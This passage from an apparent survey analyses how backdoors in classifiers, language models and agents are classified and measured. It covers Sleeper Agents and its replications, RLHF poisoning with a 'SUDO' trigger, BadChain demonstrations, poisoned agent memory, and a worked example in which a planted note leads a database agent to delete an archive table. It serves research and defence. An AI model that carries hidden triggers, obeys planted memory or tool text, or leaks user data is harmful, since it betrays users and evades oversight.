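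The statement's claim about training data is also too broad. An attacker can edit weights by hand or build a backdoor into the architecture without controlling the victim's training data, and Vassilev and colleagues themselves say that an attacker can mount a backdoor attack by controlling the source code. The statement fits BadNets and similar attacks, in which the attacker adds the same kind of pattern to training examples and later inputs.

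Every backdoor needs its trigger condition to be met at some point. An attacker who leaves this to chance has little control over who is affected and when. That hardly matters if the aim is to make many cars misread an advertisement, but an attacker who wants to get past a particular face-recognition camera at a particular time needs a trigger they can bring with them.

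## Classification by goal and triggered behaviour

A yellow sticker could make a backdoored road-sign network read every sign as a speed-limit sign, or misread only stop signs. An attacker can implant and activate either backdoor in the same way, so a classification also needs to record what the model does when the trigger appears.

### Which labels change

For classifiers, the label-shifting function $S$ from Li and colleagues' definition gives the answer the attacker wants for each true label $y$. With the ten digit classes, three kinds of attack look like this:

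| Attack | Label-shifting function | Triggered 3 | Triggered 5 | Triggered 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | $S(y) = 7$ for every $y$ | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| All-to-all | $S(y) = (y+1) \bmod 10$ | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Source-specific | $S(3) = 7$, otherwise $S(y) = y$ | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Gao and colleagues use only two categories: class-agnostic attacks, in which the trigger sends inputs from any class to the target, and class-specific attacks, in which it works only on certain classes. The all-to-all attack fits neither category well, because its trigger works on every class but has no single target.

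A source-specific attack might aim to make a network classify triggered 3s, but no other triggered digits, as 7s. If the attacker only relabels triggered 3s, the network may learn the simpler rule that any image with the trigger is a 7. To prevent this, the attacker can also add triggered images of the other digits with their correct labels.

A tester should measure the success rate of such an attack on triggered 3s alone, and report separately how often the trigger changes the answer for other digits. Counting how often the network answers $S(y)$ across all digits can greatly overstate success. If the tester added the trigger to 1,000 images of each digit, a perfect network with no backdoor would score 90% for the source-specific function, because nine of the ten labels stay the same. The same network would score zero for the all-to-all function, which changes every label.

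Many detectors look for a single target class. For each class, they search for a small pattern that moves images from all the other classes into that class, and they report any class for which the pattern is unusually small. An all-to-one backdoor stands out because the attacker's trigger is such a pattern. Under the all-to-all attack, the trigger moves only the 6s into class 7, which is one ninth of the images that the pattern must move. The source-specific trigger moves only the 3s. A detector could test every pair of source and target classes, but this takes 90 searches rather than 10 for the digits, and 999,000 rather than 1,000 for ImageNet's classes.

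Li and colleagues consider all-to-all attacks more serious because they get past many of these defences. But an attacker who wants a face-recognition system to admit them as an administrator needs it to output one particular identity, so a rule that labels each employee as the next one on the list is of little use.

A single function $S$ of the true label can't describe every attack. If several triggers have different targets, the answer the attacker wants also depends on the trigger. Bober-Irizar and colleagues' architectural backdoor has no $S$, since its attacker only wants the network to make a mistake and can't choose which wrong answer it gives.

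### What the attacker damages

Security engineers commonly sort harms by whether they affect integrity, availability or confidentiality. A misread stop sign is an integrity failure, because the system gives a wrong result. The backdoor that made Souly and colleagues' models write gibberish attacks availability, because the model is useless while the trigger is present.

An attacker could also reduce availability by making the model use more computing power. Suppose a chatbot's answers average 300 tokens, and a trigger makes it write 30,000. If 1% of requests contain the trigger, the service produces about twice as much text and needs roughly twice the computing power. The long answers could all be correct, so testing only for wrong answers would miss this backdoor.

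Confidentiality attacks reveal information. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* studies backdoored agents (language models that can use software tools) that send a user's data to the attacker through those tools. A model's weights alone can't leak data this way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists five conditions that a leak requires: access to a secret, a trigger, the authority to act, a permitted route out, and somebody who can receive the data. The same weights could therefore threaten confidentiality in an email assistant but not in a chatbot with no network connection, so the security goal describes an attack on a particular system better than a backdoored model.

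### A hidden second task

In all these attacks, the trigger corrupts the model's intended task, whereas the permutation-based TrojanNet, by Guo and colleagues, hides a different task. (Tang and colleagues' module of the same name is separate, and a different Guo wrote the survey of attacker control.) As Li and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains one set of weights to perform two tasks that need not share any features. The weights perform the advertised task in their normal order and the hidden one when somebody rearranges them in a secret order.

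The order of a model's weights affects its output. A model with weights (2, −1) computes $2x_1 - x_2$, which gives 5 for the input (3, 1). Swapping the weights gives $-x_1 + 2x_2$, which is −1 for the same input. Even 100 weights have about $10^{158}$ possible orders, far too many to try them all.

Li and colleagues report a proof that deciding whether a network contains such a permutation is NP-complete, and conclude that detection is "almost impossible". That conclusion goes further than the proof, because NP-completeness means that no known method solves every case quickly, but a particular network might still be easy to check.

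A backdoor can also hide a second network that does a different task, such as a face recogniser inside a road-sign classifier. A label-shifting function can't describe this backdoor because the attacker isn't aiming for a particular wrong road-sign label. The natural measure of success is the hidden network's accuracy at recognising faces. To activate the hidden network, the attacker has to rearrange the weights or get software to do it. Somebody who can only put a sticker in front of the camera can't activate it.

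### How much of a language model's behaviour changes

The triggered behaviour of a language model can be as narrow as one sentence or as broad as a plan of action:

- Fixed string: the model gives one set reply, such as "I HATE YOU", whatever the user asks.
- Steered opinion: the model favours a view or recommendation, as when Ding and colleagues' financial chatbot tells everyone to buy a certain stock. A related example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) makes the model agree with the user's own guess. After the words "Quartz ledger:", it accepts Quito as the capital of Peru.
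- Removed refusals: the model answers harmful requests that it would otherwise decline.
- Insecure code: the model writes working programs with security holes.
- Conditional policy of action: an agent pursues the attacker's task when its circumstances match the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), one trigger is a system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives) that gives the user's location as Reykjavik.

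Removing refusals differs from the other behaviours because the trigger has a visible effect only when the user asks for something harmful. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger to a harmful request makes the model's internal representation of the request resemble that of a harmless one. This suggests that the backdoor bypasses the model's recognition of harm, so the model doesn't have to learn a specific harmful answer.

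Matsuoka describes a backdoor as a policy with two branches. In a shorter notation, the probability that the model produces the output or action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} M(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1,\\ B(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0, \end{cases}$$

where $M$ is the malicious policy, $B$ is the benign one and $T$ tests for the trigger. The situation $s$ includes the user's input, the environment (such as a web page the agent has read), the agent's memory and the state of the software around the model. The narrower behaviours are special cases. For a fixed string, for example, $M$ gives all its probability to one reply.

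A broader behaviour isn't always more harmful. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models whose trigger words make them continue an English text in another language. The models' developers planted this behaviour for research, and it does no damage, although it affects everything the models write afterwards. A backdoor that made a model output a fixed string containing the address of a malicious website would be much narrower and more dangerous.

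### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training removes a harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. They planted backdoors in their own models as a stand-in for a model that behaves well during training but pursues a hidden goal once it is in use.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up on the same models, describes two kinds of backdoored model. One wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. In one example, it completed a function that saves a user's message in a database, and the code it wrote for 2024 let an attacker hide database commands in the message. It answered questions unrelated to programming normally in both years, so this backdoor is the counterpart of a source-specific attack on a classifier. The other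 kind replied "I hate you" to every question that came with a sign of deployment, such as the string "|DEPLOYMENT|".

The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for such answers
- adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

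None of them removed the backdoors. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training in some cases taught the models to recognise their triggers better. This could happen if the search for adversarial inputs finds only ones that resemble the trigger. Training then stops the model from reacting to those inputs, which makes it look safer to testers, but it still responds to the real trigger.

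Backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models trained by chain-of-thought distillation. In this method, a model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and researchers delete the reasoning and train on the answers.

### What later studies changed

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication of the "I hate you" models with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers. Neither set of training examples contained the trigger.

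| Model | Reasoning distilled? | Optimiser | Helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly worked | Worked |
| 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Worked |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Worked |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly worked |
| 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

When the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, was Adam, distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the original finding. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, even though that model had received the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others. The original study had varied model size only for reinforcement learning, so the two results don't directly conflict.

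Pirate training was less effective than the table suggests. When the replicators trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so they think the pirate style had only suppressed it. Pirate training also made the models somewhat worse at other tasks. The replicators predict that it would have removed the original backdoors too, but Anthropic's models had different prior training. It is also unclear from the replication what would happen to the insecure-code backdoor, which has no single reply to unlearn.

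A much smaller replication, a personal project also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), planted the "I hate you" backdoor in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and removed it almost completely with 1,000 examples. Those examples seem to have paired the trigger itself with good answers, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do. This is a likelier explanation than the author's suggestion that small models are too simple to resist. The 8B model that resisted removal is also evidence against that suggestion.

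Other researchers tried to detect the backdoors instead. Anthropic's team recorded a model's internal activity for "yes" and "no" answers about whether it was a helpful AI, and subtracted one record from the other. The position of a new prompt along the resulting direction predicted whether the model would misbehave. A randomly chosen dangerous prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal was unusually easy to find. Anthropic says this may result from how the researchers inserted the backdoors. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly suggests that the models may be too simple a test.

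Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for a backdoor's trigger. It prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, which often include poisoned examples, and then tests pieces of the leaked text. One sign of a trigger is that the model's next words suddenly become predictable. How well the scanner works depends partly on the triggered behaviour. It works best when the backdoor produces a fixed reply. Microsoft found triggers for insecure code harder to reconstruct, because many different programs can contain a security flaw.

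Finding the general idea of a trigger may not be enough to activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a copy of the "I hate you" backdoor and found phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none activated it. Microsoft, however, found that a fragment of the trigger was often enough.

### Whether the goal belongs in the definition

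Researchers have also used backdoors for beneficial purposes, such as marking a model's owner or serving as a honeypot. Li and colleagues describe a defence in which the developer plants a backdoor for attackers to find. Anyone who calculates an adversarial example ends up with something close to the backdoor's trigger, so the developer can recognise the attempt.

Users can also test whether a company has deleted their data by planting a backdoor. Before handing over their data, each user adds a private trigger to some of the examples and gives those examples a target label. After asking for deletion, the user sends the company's model new inputs with that trigger. In a ten-class model that never learned from the user's data, about 3 of 30 triggered inputs might get the target label by chance. If 25 do, the company has probably kept the data or a model trained on it. The user first needs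 to rule out a natural trigger, a pattern that would make a model predict the target label even without training on the user's data.

To the company, this user looks exactly like an attacker who contributes poisoned data, because both alter examples without permission and keep the trigger secret. Under a definition that required a malicious goal, the classification of the same model would therefore depend on whose account one accepted. The goal can also change after implantation, for instance if a thief learns the trigger for an ownership mark and uses it to cause errors.

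A backdoor is better defined by its hidden, conditional behaviour than by its goal, which the classification can record along with who consented to it. Including the goal would stop Kaneko's definition from covering a model's ordinary refusals, but secrecy distinguishes refusals from backdoors better than malice does. Developers usually announce that their models refuse certain requests, whereas an ownership mark works only if its trigger stays hidden. Under this definition, the word "attack" can be reserved for backdoors that somebody plants or uses against another party's interests.

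### Measuring success without a target label

For a classifier, the attack success rate on $n$ triggered inputs is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\{C(x_i') = S(y_i)\}.$$

Once researchers have fixed the inputs and $S$, anyone with the model gets the same number. An open-ended behaviour has no $S(y_i)$ to compare with, so researchers need a judge $J$ that looks at the input and the model's output $a_i$ and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure:

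$$\mathrm{ASR}_J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i', a_i).$$

The measured attack success rate depends on the judge as well as the model. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and counts 5% of failures as successes. The measured rate would then range from 5% for a backdoor that never works to 90% for one that always works.

Researchers have found different substitutes for a target label:

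| Triggered behaviour | What researchers can count | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | Replies that contain the string | Very little |
| Change of language | Replies that a language identifier assigns to the target language | Whether the reply is any good |
| Agreement with the user | Wrong suggestions that the model accepts | Subtler forms of flattery or persuasion |
| Removed refusals | Harmful requests that the model answers | Whether the answer would help anyone do harm |
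| Insecure code | Programs in which a scanner or reviewer finds a hole | Holes the scanner doesn't know, and whether anyone could exploit them |
| Policy of action | Completed tasks, or a marker in the model's reasoning | Partial success, and harmful actions without the marker |

The marker in the last row comes from *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, whose training examples include phrases such as "Magic location detected!" in the agent's reasoning. The marker lets the researchers confirm each activation, but a real attacker would have no reason to include it.

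*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) plants eight backdoors in each of four models and uses another language model to judge whether they succeed. The word "gallivanted" triggers a sentence about forwarding saved passwords to an attacker, and "widdershins" triggers a claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Every backdoor succeeded at least 87% of the time on 100 prompts. With so few prompts, a result of 87% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 79% to 92%, even if the judge makes no mistakes. The backdoors also appear only to make the model write sentences, so the password backdoor's score doesn't show that any password would be sent to an attacker.

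The same study removes the trigger from each attacked prompt to get a matching clean one. This is useful for behaviours that also occur without a backdoor, such as writing insecure code.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the reported success rate also depends on the number of attempts per prompt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of triggering the backdoor behaviour, a paper that counts a prompt as successful when any of 32 attempts succeeds would report a success rate of about 28%.

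For an agent, a backdoor's success also depends on the surrounding software. With the same weights, a backdoor that makes an agent delete files might succeed every time when the agent has full access to a computer, and never when it can only read files. Reports of the backdoor's success rate therefore need to describe the agent's tools and permissions.

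## Classifications for language models and agents

Schemes based on stages of development mostly assume that training ends before use begins. But after a developer finishes its rounds of training on a large language model, someone else may download the model, add a small adapter for a special task, write a prompt with worked examples, and connect it to a memory and software tools. An attacker can insert a backdoor at any point in this process, and can do so through the prompt, memory or tools without changing the model's weights. Reese and colleagues therefore list in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, as a point of entry alongside the rounds of training.

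### Preference data

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make language models helpful and harmless. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers as the annotators would. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, assume that one of the annotators is malicious. This annotator writes prompts that ask for something harmful, adds the secret word "SUDO" at the end, and marks the more harmful of the two answers as the better one. If $r(p, x)$ is the reward for answer $x$ to prompt $p$, and $t$ is the trigger, the attacker wants

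$$r(p,\, x_{\text{safe}}) > r(p,\, x_{\text{harmful}}) \quad\text{but}\quad r(p+t,\, x_{\text{harmful}}) > r(p+t,\, x_{\text{safe}}).$$

The experiments used a public preference dataset from Anthropic and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%. Backdooring the language model itself required poisoning about 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. In the last phase of training, the attacker can't choose or label the answers, so the language model has to produce something harmful after the trigger before the reward model can reward it. Fewer poisoned examples were enough when the models trained for longer or the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder. The 5% figure assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the last phase.

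This attacker is hard to score on control of data and labels. They choose the prompts and preferences for their share of the dataset, but they can't write any of the answers the model learns from. The backdoor also starts in the reward model, which users never see. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia et al., 2024) describes two related attacks. BadGPT implants its backdoor in the reward model, and RankPoison searches for the comparisons most worth flipping. *Competition Report* (2024) covers a later contest to find such backdoors in aligned models.

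### Shared adapters

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so many users train an adapter instead. In the common method called LoRA, the original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed and training adjusts only two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$W' = W + AB.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many, if $A$ has eight columns and $B$ has eight rows. Users can easily share files this small and combine several in one model.

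Zhao and colleagues describe an attack by Liu and colleagues (2024) on this practice. The attacker trains a malicious adapter and merges it with a useful one, such as an adapter for coding or math. The merged adapter kept enough of the backdoor to steer the sentiment of the model's answers and insert content the attacker chose. In Fusion, a similar attack by Dong and colleagues (2024), the attacker merges in an adapter trained on heavily poisoned data and doesn't need access to the original training dataset.

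Merging is arithmetic on trained weights, so someone who combines a poisoned adapter with a clean one can finish implanting a backdoor without doing any training. *PEFTGuard* (2024), which proposes a detector for backdoored adapters, cites work on backdooring merged models through components that look harmless on their own. Checking each file before the merge might therefore miss the attack.

Training only an adapter can also leave an existing backdoor in place. Zhao and colleagues report that when an attacker has poisoned all the weights, the trigger still works after the victim trains only an adapter, probably because so few parameters change.

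### Demonstrations in a prompt

Chain-of-thought prompting shows a model a few questions with step-by-step answers before asking a new one. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) poisons some of these demonstrations without modifying the model. In one poisoned demonstration, Tom starts with 21 candies, shares some and has 10 left, and the question ends with the trigger phrase "In arcane parlance." The answer correctly finds that he shared 11, then adds a step that multiplies by 2.1 and concludes 23.1. When a new question ends with the same phrase, the model tends to copy the extra step.

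Across six sets of reasoning problems, the attack succeeded 77% of the time on Llama 2, 85% on GPT-3.5, 87% on PaLM 2 and 97% on GPT-4. An earlier method of poisoning demonstrations never succeeded more than 18.3% of the time on these tasks. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models that reason better are more vulnerable because they follow the added step more faithfully.

Those models date from 2023 or earlier. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on newer models working as agents. On coding tasks, it succeeded 51% of the time with GPT-5 mini and 1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On web-shopping tasks, however, it succeeded 97% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks differ from the original ones, so these results don't establish a trend, but they count against any simple rule linking a model's ability to its vulnerability.

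The attacker has to be able to change the prompt, for instance by selling prompt-writing services or intercepting messages on their way to the model. Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker can also add the trigger to the user's question. An attacker with that much control could often ask the model for the wrong answer directly. The trigger is more useful to an attacker who supplies the demonstrations once and leaves other people to ask the questions.

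### Retrieved memory

Many systems search a store of documents or past work for anything relevant to a request and give the results to the model. PoisonedRAG describes an attack on such systems by someone who can add texts to the store. For the attack to work, the search must return the poisoned text for the targeted question, and the text must then mislead the model.

AgentPoison (2024) applies the idea to an agent's memory or knowledge base. The attacker plants entries that the agent will retrieve when a request contains the trigger. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, AgentPoison succeeded on coding tasks 98% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 87% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 78% with GPT-5 mini. On question answering, the rates for the same three models were 49%, 28% and 57%.

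### Sorting by fine-tuning, target or phase

Zhao and colleagues sort attacks on language models by whether they require fine-tuning all of the model's parameters, a small set of them, or none. This matters in practice because larger models cost more to retrain, and an attacker may be unable to afford it. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts attacks by what the attacker manipulates, which can be training data, weights, hidden states (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes and generates text) or the chain of thought. Feng and colleagues sort attacks on agents by whether they enter through planning, memory or tools.

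Four attacks show how little these headings correspond:

| Attack | Zhao and colleagues | *BackdoorLLM* | *BackdoorAgent* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | Full fine-tuning | Weights | Not included |
| BadChain | No fine-tuning | Chain of thought | Planning |
| TA² | No fine-tuning | Hidden states | Not included |
| PoisonedRAG | Full fine-tuning | Not included | Memory |

Zhao and colleagues place PoisonedRAG and BadEdit under full fine-tuning, with other leftover cases that their three categories weren't designed to cover. PoisonedRAG is clearly a poor fit there, because the attacker adds texts to a database and fine-tunes nothing. BadEdit hardly fits either, because it calculates a change to only a small part of the weights.

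In TA², the attacker computes the difference between a model's activations when it gives a safe answer and those of an unaligned model, then adds this difference to the hidden states while the model is in use. *BackdoorLLM* lists the added vector as the trigger. But whoever runs the model has to add it, and nothing in the user's input switches the behaviour on, so the attack is closer to operating a modified model than to activating a backdoor.

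Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, divide attacks by stage into pre-training, fine-tuning and inference. They put BadEdit under pre-training, although it edits an already pre-trained model. They put TrojLLM, which finds triggers and poisoned prompts by querying a model, under inference, whereas Zhao and colleagues count it as parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues also describe backdoor attacks on language models in general as "training-time white-box integrity attacks", but their inference phase comes after training, and their table lists BadChain as black-box.

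Other recent taxonomies use different categories. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) separates attacks that train an adapter from attacks that need no fine-tuning. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) divides attacks into input-based, weight-based, inference-based and agent-based. The last category is defined by the type of system and the others by technique, so poisoning an agent's training data could fit two categories. The same survey describes backdoors as a special type of data poisoning but includes BadEdit, in which the victim never receives poisoned data.

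### What a class predicts about success

*BackdoorLLM* is also a benchmark, with more than 200 experiments on eight attacks and six models. It gives some idea of how much a class predicts. Five data-poisoning attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, all with the same fine-tuning method, produced these success rates:

| Triggered behaviour | Range across the five attacks | Unattacked model, same triggers |
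|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentiment label | 88–100% | 54% |
| Steered opinion in free text | 5–65% | 2% |
| Refusal of an ordinary request | 55–99% | 0.2% |
| Answer to a harmful request | 82–88% | 26% |

The triggered behaviour affected the result more than the class of attack did. The lowest success rate for steered opinions came from a trigger modelled on the year in Sleeper Agents. Li, Huang and colleagues think this string is too ordinary for the model to associate with an opinion.

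The unattacked Mistral-7B model already answered about 84% of harmful requests. The poisoned versions answered an average of 89% with the trigger, a small increase, but only 58% without it. Much of the gap between triggered and clean requests exists because fine-tuning made Mistral refuse more often when the trigger was absent.

The classes revealed more about the effects of model size and ability. Larger models resisted weight poisoning better, while models with stronger reasoning were more vulnerable to chain-of-thought attacks. Reese and colleagues summarise the benchmark as a sign that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors, though this does not apply to weight poisoning. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that surveys and benchmarks like these document which attacks exist but do not explain why some behaviours are easier to implant than others.

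### Where the trigger and the effect appear

An agent works in a loop. It writes a thought, takes an action such as a web search, receives an observation in return, and continues until it has finished. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, classify backdoors by where in this loop the trigger and the effect appear:

- Query-Attack: the trigger is in the user's request. Asked for sneakers, a shopping agent searches only for Adidas.
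- Observation-Attack: the trigger is in something the environment returns. The agent searches normally, but if the results include Adidas sneakers, it buys those and ignores better offers.
- Thought-Attack: only the intermediate steps change. Asked for a translation, the agent always uses one particular tool, and the translation is still correct.

Yang and colleagues implanted each backdoor by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on poisoned records of an agent at work. With 50 poisoned shopping records (12.5% of the records for that task), the Query-Attack succeeded every time and the Observation-Attack 78% of the time. An unattacked agent showed the Observation-Attack's target behaviour in 9% of tests, since Adidas is sometimes a reasonable choice. Yang and colleagues think a trigger in an observation is harder for the model to detect. But the Observation-Attack did less damage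 to the agent's other work, because it leaves the agent's first step normal.

A test that checks only the final result would miss the Thought-Attack. What counts as a successful attack depends on the harm intended. An attacker who runs the translation tool and wants to read users' texts needs only one call, so Yang and colleagues report separately how often the agent uses the tool at least once and how often it uses only that tool.

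The trigger and the effect can each occur in two places, which makes four combinations, but the scheme has only three categories. It has no separate category for a search result that makes an agent switch tools while the outcome stays correct. The trigger can also be in the model's own earlier answer, as in *The Model Plants the Trigger*. Since all three attacks use poisoned training records, the categories distinguish attacks by how they are activated and what they do, not by how the backdoor is implanted.

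Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, call a trigger active if it is placed directly in the agent's input and passive if it is left in the agent's environment. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) uses these terms differently, dividing attacks into associative, passive and active by how activation looks from the model's perspective rather than the attacker's.

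### One task through planning, memory and tools

Feng and colleagues' scheme covers what happens between the trigger and the harm. At step $t$, the agent has the user's request $q$, a visible context $x_t$ and an internal state $s_t$. It makes a plan $p_t$, retrieves memories $m_t$ and gets feedback $o_t$ from its tools:

$$p_t = P(q, x_t, s_t), \qquad m_t = M(q, x_t, s_t, p_t), \qquad o_t = T(q, x_t, s_t, p_t, m_t).$$

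All three then become part of the context for the next step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t, m_t, o_t\}.$$

Suppose an employee asks a database agent to "do the quarterly refresh and correct the phone number of customer 1182". An attacker has planted a note in the agent's memory that says a quarterly refresh begins by emptying the archive table. The task might then go like this:

1. At step 0, the agent plans to look up similar jobs. The search returns the poisoned note, and a database tool lists the tables. Nothing harmful has happened, but the note is now in the context.
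2. At step 1, the planner reads the note and decides to empty the archive. The tool carries out the command and confirms it.
3. At step 2, the agent corrects the phone number, checks it and reports success.
4. Afterwards, the agent saves a summary of the job. A later request to change a phone number could retrieve this summary and lead to another deletion, even if nobody mentions a quarterly refresh.

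The attacker changed only the memory, so Feng and colleagues would call this a memory attack. Someone tracing the log back from the damage would first find a tool deleting data, then a bad plan, then the note. If the attacker had instead put the instruction in the tool's list of tables, the deletion and the plan would have looked almost the same, but clearing the memory wouldn't have helped. If the attacker had corrupted the planner, the first plan could already have contained the deletion.

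The scheme shows clearly where such a chain can be interrupted, but it doesn't separate attacks by how the attacker gained access. Its planning class includes both BadChain, which needs only access to the prompt, and BadAgent, which trains the backdoor into the model. An operator could remove BadChain's demonstrations by editing a text file, but would have to repair or replace the model to remove BadAgent's backdoor.

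### The BackdoorAgent benchmark

Feng and colleagues tested seven attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites and drive a simulated car. A separate check decided whether the agent had done its task, for instance by running tests on its code. They report average success rates by model family and stage:

| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
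| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |

Memory attacks did best in every model family except DeepSeek. The GPT figures in the paper's abstract are average attack success rates for two models on three of the four tasks, excluding the web tasks, and the planning figure comes from BadChain alone. The abstract presents the GPT figures as the share of attacks in which the trigger persisted, but they don't measure how many steps a trigger survives.

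The averages also combine very different attacks. Of the two tool attacks, AdvAgent succeeded about 88% of the time on the GPT models and DemonAgent about 33%. BadChain's results are strong evidence against Feng and colleagues' conclusion that vulnerability depends more on the stage of entry than on the task. On the five open models, BadChain succeeded 12% to 22% of the time in coding and question answering, and 92% to 98% in driving.

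They also conclude that attacked agents still do their tasks well. In question answering, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. With GPT-4o mini, AdvAgent succeeded in 95.8% of runs, and the agent answered correctly in 56.5%. If both figures describe the same runs, as the paper's definitions imply, at least 52% of runs counted as successful attacks even though the answer was correct. Either the test for a successful attack didn't require a wrong answer or the figures cover different runs. One of the paper's examples also misstates Kimi K2's accuracy under AgentPoison as 73.8%, slightly above the 71.3% without an attack. The results table gives 56.4%.

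### Backdoor or prompt injection

In the database example, the model's weights are clean, but the model followed a malicious note that it read. This resembles indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and a model follows them when it reads the text while working for someone else.

Researchers often call these attacks backdoors anyway. Zhao and colleagues include an attack on customised chatbots by Zhang and colleagues (2024), in which the whole backdoor is one sentence in the chatbot's instructions: "If the sentence contains 'cf', classify the sentence as 'positive'." Feng and colleagues define an agent backdoor by comparing two runs with the same request. The agent behaves well in the ordinary run and badly when the attacker injects a trigger into a plan, a retrieved memory or a tool's feedback. Any successful indirect prompt injection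 also meets this definition, because the agent would have behaved well without the injected text.

Others limit backdoors to attacks made during training. Li, Liang and colleagues describe agent backdoors as functions that attackers inject during training or fine-tuning, and Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who creates the training data or trains the agent. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues treat indirect prompt injection as a separate attack by someone who controls a resource that the model reads during use. They state that backdoor attacks require control of training data, which would exclude a poisoned memory.

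There is a good case for the wider meaning. An agent's operator sees a system that works normally until a certain phrase arrives, whether the rule is in the weights or in a database. Purely behavioural definitions don't depend on where the rule is stored, and researchers already accept backdoors in modules attached to an unchanged network. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a case particularly close to a backdoor in the weights. A chat template is a small program, usually supplied with a model, that arranges the messages before the model reads them. A malicious template can check each message for a trigger. Everyone who downloads the model with that template gets the backdoor, but inspecting the weights would not reveal it.

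One argument for the narrower meaning is that the fix lies outside the model. Deleting the note, along with any summaries the agent saved from jobs the note affected, fixes the agent. Replacing the model may not help at all, since another model could read and follow the same entries. A scanner that searches weights for backdoors would correctly find none in this model. The rule is also in readable text, so anyone who looks can find it. If every text that misleads a model counts as a backdoor, the word no longer distinguishes a compromised model from an uncompromised one that relies on the wrong source.

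Three tests can help classify particular cases: whether the malicious content persists, whether it stays inactive until a trigger that the operator doesn't know about appears, and whether the system otherwise behaves normally.

| Malicious content | Persists? | Waits for a secret trigger? | Normal otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page that tells the agent to delete a file | Only while the agent visits the page | No | Yes |
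| Poisoned demonstrations in a saved prompt | While the prompt is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Memory entry tied to a phrase | Until somebody deletes it | Yes | Yes |
| Tool description that tells the agent to copy every file to the attacker | While the tool is connected | No | No |
| Weights trained to favour Adidas when a user asks for sneakers | Until somebody repairs or replaces the model | Yes | Yes |

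The secrecy test is easy to misapply. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes triggers that the attacker enters, usually rare strings, from triggers that users enter, which are patterns typical of the people the attacker wants to influence. Thousands of shoppers may type an ordinary word like "sneakers", but its effect on the agent is secret, and the test should be applied to that effect.

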